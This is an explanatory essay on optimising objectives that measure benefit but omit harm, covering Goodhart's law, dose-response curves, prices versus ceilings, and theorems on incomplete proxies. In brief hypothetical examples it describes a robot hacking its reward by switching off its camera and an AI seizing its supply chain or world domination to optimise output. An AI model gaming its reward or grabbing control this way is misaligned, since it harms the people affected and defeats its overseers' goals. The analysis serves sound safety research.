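# Optimising a measure of benefit that leaves out harm

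## What it means for an objective to leave out harm

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise, such as profit for a trading program or hours of viewing for a video site. Many objectives measure the benefit of an action but not its harm, so a system that maximises one of them may cause a very large increase in harm for a very small gain in benefit. AI safety researchers have written about this problem since at least 2014, mostly in the context of robots and software agents. It can arise wherever people use a single number to guide decisions, as when a school relies on test scores or a government on GDP.

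Many fields besides AI work with a fixed objective. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. Because outcomes are usually uncertain, the quantity to maximise is normally an expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the model works on something like a simulated Go board, where the designers can state the whole objective. Elsewhere, he sees very little chance that anyone will state it completely and correctly. For a medical treatment, for example, the relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows them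 all at the start of a case.

### Three delivery schedules

A fictional delivery depot can run one of three schedules. The first moves 96 parcels an hour and leads to one injury a year. The second moves 99 parcels and leads to 10 injuries, and the third moves 100 and leads to 200. A system whose objective is parcels per hour picks the third, because it moves the most parcels and the objective doesn't include injuries.

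Parcels per hour is a *benefit proxy*, an objective that measures some or all of the good an action does but has no separate *harm term*, the part of an objective that subtracts something for harm done. It is still fine as a count of parcels. *True utility* is how good the outcome is once everything people care about counts, harm included. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when proxies fail, Neth presumes that true utility is too complicated to write down. Suppose, though, that we could write it down for the depot, and that one injury a year is as bad as losing a tenth of a parcel an hour. At 4,000 working hours a year, each injury then counts as 400 lost parcels. This figure is crude, but it lets us show the arithmetic.

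| Schedule | Parcels an hour (benefit proxy) | Injuries a year | True utility (parcels minus 0.1 × injuries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 1 | 95.9 |
| Second | 99 | 10 | 98.0 |
| Third | 100 | 200 | 80.0 |

The proxy and true utility both rise from the first schedule to the second, so a manager who had seen only those two schedules would have good reason to trust the parcel count. From the second to the third, the proxy rises by one parcel but true utility falls by 18. This is *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives nearly the same definition for AI training, a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

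The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he said that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version specifies how bad the results are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak form, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Over-optimisation in the sense above refers only to the strong form.

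A faulty proxy can still rank options correctly. If all three schedules led to exactly 50 injuries, leaving injuries out would change every score by the same amount and keep the ranking the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to true reward plus a constant, which has the wrong values but ranks every option correctly. An omission does damage only when the missing quantity varies with the behaviour that the objective rewards. The paper also reports several possible curves under an imperfect proxy, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

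Leaving harm out of an objective is easy to confuse with reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes negative side effects from reward hacking, using a cleaning robot as its example. A robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way causes a negative side effect, but the office does get cleaner. A robot that switches off its camera so that it sees no mess has hacked its reward, and the office is as dirty as before. The depot has a side-effect problem, because its hundredth parcel is a real parcel delivered to somebody who wanted it.

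### The two halves of the claim

The claim that a maximiser will accept a very large increase in harm for a very small gain in benefit has two parts: harm becomes extreme, and the added benefit is small. Both are true in the depot, where the last step raises injuries twentyfold, by 190, and parcels by about 1%.

Each half of the claim can be true without the other. Suppose the third schedule moves 300 parcels an hour, still with 200 injuries. The harm is as extreme as before, but the benefit has tripled, and at the assumed weight of 400 parcels per injury, true utility is 280, the highest of the three. Someone may well object to running a depot that way, but they would be objecting to that weight. Now suppose the third schedule moves 100 parcels an hour with 11 injuries. The gain is as small as in the original example, but so is the added harm, and true utility is 98.9, again the highest.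 In both cases, the parcel-counting system selects the schedule with the highest true utility. So evidence that an optimised system did a lot of harm doesn't establish the whole claim, and neither does evidence that the last bit of performance was hardly worth having.

"Extreme" can mean close to the worst value that the situation allows, or a large multiple of what the harm would otherwise have been. The multiple depends heavily on the starting point. Going from the first schedule to the second multiplies injuries by ten, yet at the assumed price it is a good trade. A quantity can also reach its worst possible value without leaving people worse off than they were. In an example from Neth, true utility is the sum of two goods, happiness and beauty, and a system has a limited budget to spend on them. If the system maximises happiness alone, it drives beauty to zero and ends with a total of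 about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each good, and a slight gain if it began with 2 of each.

### Left out, netted or underpriced

An objective can mishandle harm in more than one way, and the claim does not come out the same for each.

The simplest fault in an objective is to leave harm out entirely, as the parcel count does. Amodei and colleagues describe an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment and so gives zero weight to all the others. An agent with that objective might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. The second half of the claim is best supported in this case, because when harm has zero weight, any gain justifies any amount of it. Designers could add a penalty for each known harm, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that they can list them all, since designers who think of a vase will overlook something else, such as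 an electrical socket or a wall. The researchers also expect unplanned side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of an environment often reflects what people want from it.

An objective can also leave out harm less obviously, by averaging outcomes so that each harm cancels an equal benefit. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. An objective that counts survivors scores the two equally, and so does the average treatment effect, a standard measure for choosing treatments. But compared with no treatment, the first saves 30% of patients and kills nobody who would have lived, while the second saves 40%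 and kills 10% who would have lived. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically favour the first.

That objective still counts harm, since every death lowers the average. But a death that the treatment causes cancels exactly against a death that it prevents, so a system that maximises the average will accept more harm whenever it gets at least as much extra benefit in return. Benefit minus harm cannot fall when the system moves from one action to another, so the added harm can never exceed the added benefit. The first kind of fault has no such limit. For a netted objective, then, "a great deal of harm for very little benefit" can only mean that the *net* gain was tiny, or that harm grew by a large multiple from a low base. Whether netting is a mistake is open to argument. Someone who thinks that only the number of survivors matters will say the two treatments are equally good.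 Richens and colleagues disagree, and propose an extra weight on harm, which they call harm aversion.

The remaining fault is to include a harm term but give it too little weight. The weight is usually adjustable, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses two examples to explain how large it should be. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase instead of around it, but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

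In the depot example, setting the weight on injuries too low changes the choice of schedule only if the weight falls below about 21 parcels an injury. The correct weight is 400. At 80 parcels, a fifth of that, the second schedule still scores highest. At 20 parcels, a twentieth, the third schedule wins by 99 to 98.95, and 190 more people are hurt each year.

Experimental results are also mixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained simulated agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards. Four of these gave some harm too little weight, a fault they call misweighting. According to their summary, true reward fell in only one of the four cases, a traffic controller with too small a penalty for changing lanes. It did not fall when the penalty was too small for acceleration or for an epidemic's harm to health. The fourth case, an Atari game with too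 little weight on smooth movement, is also listed as harmless, although longer training did lower true reward after an initial rise. The risk from giving a harm too little weight depends on what else the system could have done, and four cases are too few to show how often this lowers true reward.

### Where the idea comes from

The usual reference is *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment on Edge.org in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which argued that fears of AI taking over were a kind of religious mythology. Russell's worry requires only a system that is good at making decisions. He wrote that if such a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those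 variables. He compared this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

The remark rests on trade-offs. If making an omitted variable slightly worse allows an included variable to get slightly better, the maximiser keeps making that trade, because nothing in the objective limits how bad the omitted variable can get. Where no such trade exists, optimisation puts no pressure on the omitted variable, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often".

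*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, questions the remark from another side. It imagines an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 and efficient ones 15, while world domination yields 10<sup>60</sup>. An AI that maximises widgets has reason to go for the last. One with a target of 15 seems to have no such reason, and its other variables could stay near their ordinary values. (In the same way, a depot with a target of 99 parcels would settle on the second schedule.) The post then finds a hole in this reassurance. If the AI loses points for the squared distance between output *v* and 15, its expected score is

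−Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

and the first term rewards it for making output unnaturally steady. In a world full of accidents, that could mean seizing control of its supply chain. A modest target removes one pressure towards extremes and can leave another in place.

In a statistical model of a drug's effects, Richens and colleagues found that a dose that gave up 2% of the benefit avoided 90% of the harm. They described the "extreme harm values" that come from ignoring harm as an example of Goodhart's law, citing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which presents theorems about objectives that omit something of value. However, those theorems concern attributes that are absent from the objective, whereas the drug model's objective subtracts harm from benefit, so results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

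*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four mechanisms behind the law: regressional (selecting on a noisy measure also selects the noise), extremal (a relationship that held in ordinary conditions fails in unusual ones), causal (intervening on the measure breaks its link to the goal) and adversarial (other agents exploit the measure). An omitted harm fits best under the extremal type, in the variety the paper calls model insufficiency, where a simplified measure is roughly right over the familiar range and optimisation moves the system out of that range. The paper also describes an "ignored additional cause", where the goal depends on several factors but the metric tracks only some of them. The depot is an example, because parcels and injuries both matter but the objective includes only parcels.

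## How the shapes of the benefit and harm curves decide the result

The depot had only three schedules to choose from, but many other choices are a matter of degree, such as the dose of a drug, the opening hours of a factory or the number of notifications an app sends in a day. Let *d* be the size of such an action (its "dose", whatever the setting), *B*(*d*) its benefit and *H*(*d*) its harm. A system whose only objective is *B* raises *d* until *B* stops rising. How much harm this causes depends on the shapes of the two curves near the point where the system stops.

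### Smooth peaks

Some benefits rise to a peak and then fall. In *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, Crippa and Orsini (2016) estimated such a curve for aripiprazole, the antipsychotic in Richens and colleagues' drug model. The estimated peak was near 19 mg a day.

At a smooth peak the slope of *B* is zero, so a small step back of size δ loses only about ½|*B*″|δ² of benefit, where *B*″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Harm is usually not flat at the same dose. If it is still rising there, with slope *H*′, the step saves about *H*′δ of harm. Halving the step halves the saving but cuts the loss to a quarter. The harm saved per unit of benefit lost is

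2*H*′ / (|*B*″|δ)

which grows without limit as δ shrinks. Anyone who puts any price at all on harm will want a dose at least slightly below the peak.

This argument shows that the peak dose is too high, but it might be only a little too high. Pannell (2006), in *Thinking like an economist 24*, describes flat peaks as very common in economics and complains that economists mostly ignore them. In his example of lime spread on acidic soil in Western Australia, the most profitable rate is 2.7 tonnes a hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 comes within 5% of the maximum payoff. A farmer could therefore use a third less lime and lose no more than 5% of the payoff. If lime did harm in proportion to the quantity used, that harm would fall by only a third.

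Suppose that *B* = 100 − (*d* − 10)², which peaks at a dose of 10. Two possible harm curves are a straight line and a curve that doubles with every unit of dose.

| Dose | Benefit | Harm if *H* = 2*d* | Harm if *H* = 2<sup>*d*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 99 | 18 | 512 |
| 8 | 96 | 16 | 256 |

Lowering the dose from 10, where benefit peaks, to 9 reduces benefit by 1%. It reduces harm by 10% on the straight line and by 50% on the doubling curve. If one unit of harm cancels one unit of benefit, the best dose on the straight line is 9, where true utility is 81. At dose 10 it is 80, so a system that ignored harm would do almost as well. On the doubling curve, the best dose is about 4.1, with a true utility of 48, while dose 10 has a true utility of −924. The benefit curve is the same in both cases, so a flat peak alone does not make harm extreme.

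### Benefits that level off

Many benefits never fall but come closer and closer to a limit. The standard example in pharmacology is the Emax model, which relates a drug's effect to its concentration *C* in the body:

effect = Emax × *C* / (C50 + *C*)

Emax is the largest possible effect, and C50 is the concentration that gives half of it. *Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Drug Delivery* derives the model by assuming that effect is proportional to the fraction of receptors occupied by the drug. Drug molecules attach to free receptors at a rate proportional to their concentration, and they leave occupied receptors at a constant rate. When the two rates balance, the occupied fraction is *C* / (*K* + *C*), where *K* is the concentration that fills half the receptors. At low concentrations most receptors are free, so doubling the drug nearly doubles the effect, though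 this approximation is poor above about 20% of the maximum effect. At high concentrations most receptors are already occupied, so extra drug adds little effect.

Holford, in *Pharmacodynamic principles and the time course of immediate drug effects*, points out that nobody can observe the maximum effect, Emax, directly, because reaching it would require an infinite concentration. Doubling the concentration from C50 raises the effect from 50% of Emax to 67%. He describes the curve as almost flat beyond four times C50, the concentration at which the effect is 80% of Emax.

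If concentration rises in proportion to dose, the same formula holds for doses. The ED50 then takes the place of C50, and reaching a fraction *f* of the largest benefit takes a dose of ED50 × *f* / (1 − *f*). The ED95 is 19 times the ED50. With an ED50 of 10 and a largest benefit of 100, the curve is

*B* = 100*d* / (*d* + 10)

and it takes a dose of 90 to get 90% of the benefit, 990 to get 99% and 9,990 to get 99.9%. If harm is proportional to dose, the step from 90 to 990 raises benefit by 10% and multiplies harm by 11. The next step raises benefit by less than 1% and multiplies harm by another 10. And *B* has no maximum. Every larger dose gives slightly more benefit, so a system that maximises *B* stops only if something outside the curve stops it.

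Pfizer collected efficacy data on 199 compounds, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Fit for Purpose Integrated Review* found that the Emax model fitted the overwhelming majority well. The agency's reviewers cautioned that companies may have dropped many compounds with odd curves before testing them in people. The data also exclude cancer drugs and vaccines, and they cover only efficacy, so they don't show the shape of *H*.

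Many drugs have steeper curves than the basic model. Pharmacologists fit these by raising the concentrations in the formula to a power, the Hill exponent. *Interactions of the protease inhibitor, ritonavir, with common anesthesia drugs* illustrates one curve with an exponent of 10. On such a curve, going from 90% to 99.9% of the benefit takes only 1.6 times the dose, compared with 111 times on the basic curve. The last percent of benefit then adds little harm, unless harm rises very steeply. The same paper mentions that doctors may give rocuronium, a muscle relaxant, at two or three times its ED95, where a fall in concentration makes no difference to the effect.

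Researchers also tend to know least about the plateau of the curve. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* reports a trial that tested doses up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram. The trial put the ED50 at 0.064 (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.096) and the ED95 at 0.242 (0.114 to 1.948), which is well above any dose tested. The ED95 also depends on how the largest benefit is defined. Crippa and Orsini use the largest predicted effect, and the ED95 can change a great deal if that prediction covers only the tested range. In the example above, the ED95 is 190 when measured against the theoretical limit of 100. If 90 were the highest dose tested, a dose of only 59 would give 95% of the largest benefit in that range.

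### What a price on harm does

Now let each unit of dose do harm worth 0.1 units of benefit. True utility is

100*d* / (*d* + 10) − 0.1*d*

and it rises for as long as one more unit of dose adds more than 0.1 of benefit. The slope of the benefit curve is 1,000 / (*d* + 10)², which equals 0.1 when *d* is 90. At that dose benefit is 90, harm costs 9 and true utility is 81. The same step works for any curve of this form. If *B*max is the largest benefit, setting the slope equal to the price of harm gives

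best dose = √(*B*max × ED50 / price) − ED50

as long as the price is below *B*max / ED50, which is 10 in this example. At or above that price, the best dose is zero.

The square root reduces the effect of errors in the weight on harm. If the weight is 100 times too low, the square root is only 10 times too high, and the dose goes from 90 to 990. The table shows what a system would choose at several wrong weights, with true utility always calculated at the correct weight of 0.1.

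| Price in the objective | Dose chosen | Benefit | Cost of harm | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (100 times too high) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 (4 times too high) | 40 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 90 | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.025 (4 times too low) | 190 | 95 | 19 | 76 |
| 0.001 (100 times too low) | 990 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.00001 (10,000 times too low) | 9,990 | 99.9 | 999 | −899 |

Setting the weight on harm four times too high or too low loses only 5 of the 81 points gained. This fits the mixed results of Pan and colleagues on underweighted harms. An error by a factor of 100 in either direction eliminates the whole gain. For larger errors, the direction matters. A weight that is far too high leads to no treatment, so the loss stops at 81 points. The loss from a weight that is far too low has no limit, and a weight of zero leaves the dose unlimited too. Someone who knows the right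 weight only to within several orders of magnitude would do better to guess high, at least on a curve like this one.

The harm aversion λ that Richens and colleagues propose also acts as a weight on harm. Because their objective already subtracts harm from benefit, the total weight is 1 + λ. At λ = 0 the weight is therefore 1, which is correct or nearly correct, depending on one's view of harm, so their model cannot show what happens when harm has zero weight.

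### Six conditions

The very bad results in the table depend on six conditions, not just on a missing or tiny harm term, and each condition fails in some fairly ordinary case. The cases below use the same benefit curve and a true harm weight of 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

- One action has to drive both curves. An allergy to a pill's coating, for instance, does not depend on the dose if every patient takes one pill a day whatever its strength.
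- Benefit has to be nearly flat where the optimiser stops. If a shelter with 100 residents hands out one blanket each, the hundredth blanket does as much good as the first. Stopping at 99 gives up 1% of the benefit and saves about 1% of any harm from making blankets.
- Harm has to be still rising at that point. Some side effects level off too. If harm were 50*d* / (*d* + 1), it would be 49.5 at a dose of 90 and just under 50 at a dose of 990, while benefit would rise by 9. The larger dose would be the better one.
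- Nothing can cap the action. If patients cannot take more than 100 units, a system with no harm term stops at 100, where true utility is 80.9. The best possible figure is 81, so the missing harm term costs almost nothing.
- Harm must not feed back into measured benefit. Suppose that for each unit of dose, side effects make one more patient in a thousand give up the treatment and lose its benefit. Average benefit across everyone who started is then 100*d* / (*d* + 10) × (1 − *d* / 1,000), which peaks at a dose of about 90.5. The system ends up close to the best dose without any harm term.
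- The optimiser has to be strong enough to pursue the last percent. A doctor who starts at 10 and keeps a doubled dose only if it adds at least 5 points of benefit ends at 160, where true utility is 78. A program that responds to gains of a thousandth of a point would go on doubling far past 9,990.

The flatness condition makes the added benefit small, while the other conditions mostly determine how large the harm gets. The cap and the feedback are probably the easiest to overlook, because a system that has always had them can look safe for reasons its designers did not plan. For example, an app that sends too many notifications loses users, but this limits the damage only if users can leave and the benefit proxy includes their leaving.

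### A price or a ceiling

A price puts harm into the objective, so the system maximises *B* minus the price times *H*. A ceiling leaves the objective unchanged and forbids any action whose harm exceeds a fixed level. In the example, a price of 0.1 per unit of dose and a ceiling of 90 units lead to the same choice. This equivalence holds in general for curves of ordinary shape. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a planner who knows both curves exactly can get the same outcome with either instrument.

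A price and a ceiling give different results when the planner is unsure of the curves. Weitzman considered a regulator who does not know a firm's costs, but the same reasoning applies to a designer who does not know how each patient will respond. Suppose a second patient has an ED50 of 40, which the system can learn but the designer cannot. At a price of 0.1, the system gives that patient 160 units, for a true utility of 64. A ceiling of 90 units for everyone would limit that patient's true utility to 60. The price does better here because the true harm is 0.1 per unit and the system can adjust the dose to the person.

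Suppose that any dose above 100 also destroys the liver. The price of 0.1 still gives the second patient 160 units, but a ceiling of 100 protects both patients. Weitzman's own example of such a threshold is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. In terms of harm, his rule is that a ceiling is better when the harm curve bends more sharply than the benefit curve, and a price is better when it bends less sharply. He also thought that prices can go disastrously wrong more often than ceilings can, so a ceiling is the more cautious choice for a planner who is unsure of the curves' shapes.

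In machine learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for ceilings whenever a requirement is not negotiable. One of their reasons is that on some curves no penalty coefficient gives the level that people want. In their example, a system minimises a loss of cos(*x*) for *x* between 0 and π/2, and the quantity to limit is sin(*x*). With a ceiling of 0.5 on that quantity, the best solution has a loss of about 0.87. With a penalty instead, any coefficient below 1 leads to the full amount of 1 and a loss of zero, while any coefficient above 1 leads to an amount of zero and a loss of 1. No coefficient leads to an amount in between, because the loss falls faster and faster as *x* grows. The Emax curve has diminishing returns and doesn't have this problem.

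Even where a suitable coefficient on harm exists, finding it can take many training runs, because the coefficient sets how much benefit to give up for each unit of harm avoided, not how much harm remains. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding a good enough coefficient took seven training runs, but a method that works directly with the constraint can meet it in one.

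The right coefficient on harm also depends on the scale of the benefit. In the formula for the best dose, multiplying *B*max by 100 has the same effect as dividing the coefficient by 100. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a similar problem with simulated robots. Tasks with high rewards needed a larger penalty to keep the agent within the limits, and the same penalty often led to very poor performance on tasks with lower rewards. The paper's method therefore adjusts the penalty during training until the agent meets the constraint. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) adds that too large a penalty can stop an agent from exploring, while too small a penalty can have hazardous results.

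Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints help with accountability, because raising a ceiling on unsafe responses visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty's coefficient looks like routine tuning. If a developer requires a language model to give no unsafe responses but enforces this with a penalty, training may produce a model that gives a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness. They accept that penalties may suit softer preferences better, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data can still break it on new data.

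A ceiling also gives a system that maximises benefit alone no reason to limit harm below it. With a ceiling of 990 units in the drug example, the system chooses a dose of 990 instead of 90, which adds 9 points of benefit but cuts true utility from 81 to zero. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per unit below the same ceiling would bring the dose back to 90.

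## Theorems about objectives that omit something of value

The examples so far used particular curves for benefit and harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, for many curves at once, that under certain conditions a system that maximises an objective that omits something of value eventually makes people worse off. Later papers have repaired this result, extended it to other faulty objectives and asked how likely the bad outcomes are. Almost all of the theorems concern how bad things get, and few bear on how much benefit the system gains along the way.

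### A model with unmentioned attributes

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute people care about. More of any attribute is better, and each has a lower bound. A resource constraint rules out having a great deal of everything at once. A designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The others are *unmentioned attributes*. The robot moves the world through states the constraint allows until the proxy is as high as it can go. The theorems hold for every such route. The model represents harm as the loss of something good. In the depot, the unmentioned attribute would be the workers' safety, which is at its lower bound when everyone is hurt.

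Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and because users' attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero, true utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement quality brings those two to about 7.07 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a true utility of about 14.1.

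Their first theorem generalises this. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. The proof uses the trade-off behind Russell's remark. While any omitted attribute is above its lower bound, the robot can lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the state is not final.

The model assumes that such a trade is always available, but it isn't for harms like the allergy to a pill's coating. Reaching the lower bound is also not necessarily a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". To prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, they add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, however low, the set of states that reach at least that level and satisfy the resource constraint is bounded, even when the lower bounds are ignored.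 A large enough change to the world in any direction therefore either violates the resource constraint or brings true utility below that level.

Their second theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level of true utility, optimisation ends below that level, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The proof uses the same trade as before. Some state in the collection has the highest proxy score there, and from that state the robot can raise the proxy by lowering the unmentioned attribute further. The highest possible proxy score must therefore lie outside the collection, where every feasible state has true utility below the chosen level.

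Compactness usually holds because of diminishing returns. Under some technical conditions, it holds if another unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less true utility the more of that attribute there is, and this added utility eventually shrinks to zero.

### Neth's objections and his replacement conditions

Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition to add to it. His example of happiness and beauty, mentioned earlier, shows why. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the resource constraint is

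2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 6.64. The table shows the most happiness that the constraint allows at several levels of beauty. The last row shows what would happen if beauty could fall to −10.

| Beauty | Most happiness possible | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
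| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Suppose the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 6. The budget has some slack, so the system can first raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty. After that it has to give up beauty to gain happiness, and true utility falls to 4.25. If the world starts with 2 units of each, there is more slack, so true utility can rise from 4 to 6 before the system has to give up beauty and utility falls to 4.25 again. In this second case the system has still over-optimised, but people are slightly better off than they were at the start.

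Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one ends in a loss and the other in a gain. Neth writes, "The lower bound rescues us." The theorem shows that people would lose a great deal if the lower bounds were low enough, but they might not be that low.

His other objection is that compactness excludes too much. It fails for any true utility with a lower bound, because every feasible state is at least that good and the feasible states go on forever in some directions. Yet a lower bound doesn't make a proxy safe. If you compress true utility in the example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, a system that maximises happiness still ends up in the same corner.

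Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state where true utility is at its highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound today, and every affordable state in which it sits at that bound is worse than today.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that maximising it leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds when the world starts with 3 of each, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when the world starts with 2 of each.

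He also measures each kind of failure. The ideal proxy loss is the difference in true utility between the best possible state and the state the proxy leads to, which is about 2.40 here. The actual proxy loss is the difference between today's state and that final state. It is 1.75 from the first starting point and −0.25 from the second. Finding out what true utility is and maximising it is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.40 units of utility. Otherwise, the proxy is the better choice.

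Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion, but people can argue about whether it holds in a given case. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications, where the question is whether any number of papers would make up for none of them being significant. In the depot, the equivalent question is whether any number of parcels would make up for injuring every worker. If the answer is no, and the system can keep trading safety for parcels until no safety is left, then it will eventually do more harm than good. The argument doesn't show how long that takes, which Neth considers its main gap.

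### How much benefit the loss buys

Neither the compactness theorem nor Neth's conditions constrain how much benefit the system gets in exchange for the loss. In the table, cutting beauty from 1 to 0 raises happiness by only 0.08, or about 2%. If beauty had no lower bound, it could fall forever and happiness would never reach 4.33. Both halves of the claim hold there, and they also hold for the content recommender. With 1 unit each of diversity and well-being, revenue plus quality can reach 14. Giving up both units adds another 0.14, or 1%.

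These small gains come from the curved resource constraints, which have the same effect as the flat benefit curves of the previous section. Suppose instead that the levels of two goods can add up to at most zero, and that both start at zero. A good at level *s* contributes *s* to true utility when *s* is negative and 2(√(1 + *s*) − 1) when it is positive. Compactness holds, so a system that maximises only the first good can do unlimited damage.

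| Level of the omitted good | Benefit from the first good | Harm from losing the omitted good | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −99 | 18 | 99 | −81 |
| −9,999 | 198 | 9,999 | −9,801 |

The harm is extreme, and each additional unit of benefit brings more of it than the last, but the benefit also grows without limit. The theorem applies equally to this case and the happiness example, so we cannot use it to determine which of them a real system resembles.

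Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one case constructed to combine enormous harm with almost no benefit. A robot gains a tiny amount ε of an attribute in the proxy while destroying 1/ε of an unmentioned one. Their basic model allows this, since the proxy still rises. If people must plan for such a robot, the best outcome they can guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and go on to assume an "efficient" robot, which gives up unmentioned attributes only as far as its proxy gains require. They present the first robot as a worst case and do not argue that optimisers tend to behave that way.

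Sometimes the proxy leads to the best possible outcome even though it drives something valuable to its minimum. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. A system that maximises *y* alone ends with 5 of *y* and none of *x*, which gives the highest possible true utility, 10. This is because a unit of resources always does twice as much good when spent on *y* as when spent on *x*. A system that maximised *x* alone would end with a true utility of 5.

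Uncertainty about what matters doesn't by itself make it wrong to concentrate on one thing. Suppose that designers think there is a 51% chance that only happiness matters and a 49% chance that only beauty does, and that a system has 100 hours to divide between them. If each hour adds one unit of value, spending all of them on happiness has an expected value of 51 and an even split has 50, so the proxy that omits beauty is the right one. If value instead grows with the square root of the hours spent, spending them all on happiness has an expected value of 5.1 and an even split has 7.07, so omitting beauty loses more than a quarter of the value. This calculation assumes that the designers have thought of everything that might matter and given it a fair probability, which they haven't done if they have overlooked a harm.

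### Objectives that are almost right

An objective can also include everything of value and still get some of it wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who test an AI system's values against human values before deploying it, allowing a small amount of disagreement. They ask whether a system could pass this test and still have *catastrophic* values, meaning that human value falls to the lowest possible level as the system's power to optimise grows.

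In a world with finitely many states, a catastrophic system can usually pass the test. If people consider no state perfect, it can pass unless the test rules out disagreement about even a single state. The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. A system could agree with them about the first three, which are 75% of the states, but value the crash at 1 and therefore cause it. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million. If people regard some states as perfect, the test can be a little looser, because a catastrophic system must also undervalue all of those states.

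In a continuous world, no such test is strict enough. A system's value function could match the human one except for a very narrow spike at the worst state, which the system would then value above all others. A narrow enough spike brings the disagreement between the two functions below any limit, but a powerful optimiser will still find the worst state.

Neither result involves trading harm for benefit. The system crashes the trains because it is mistaken about crashes, and crashing them doesn't move passengers any faster. So these theorems support the first half of the claim but are irrelevant to the second.

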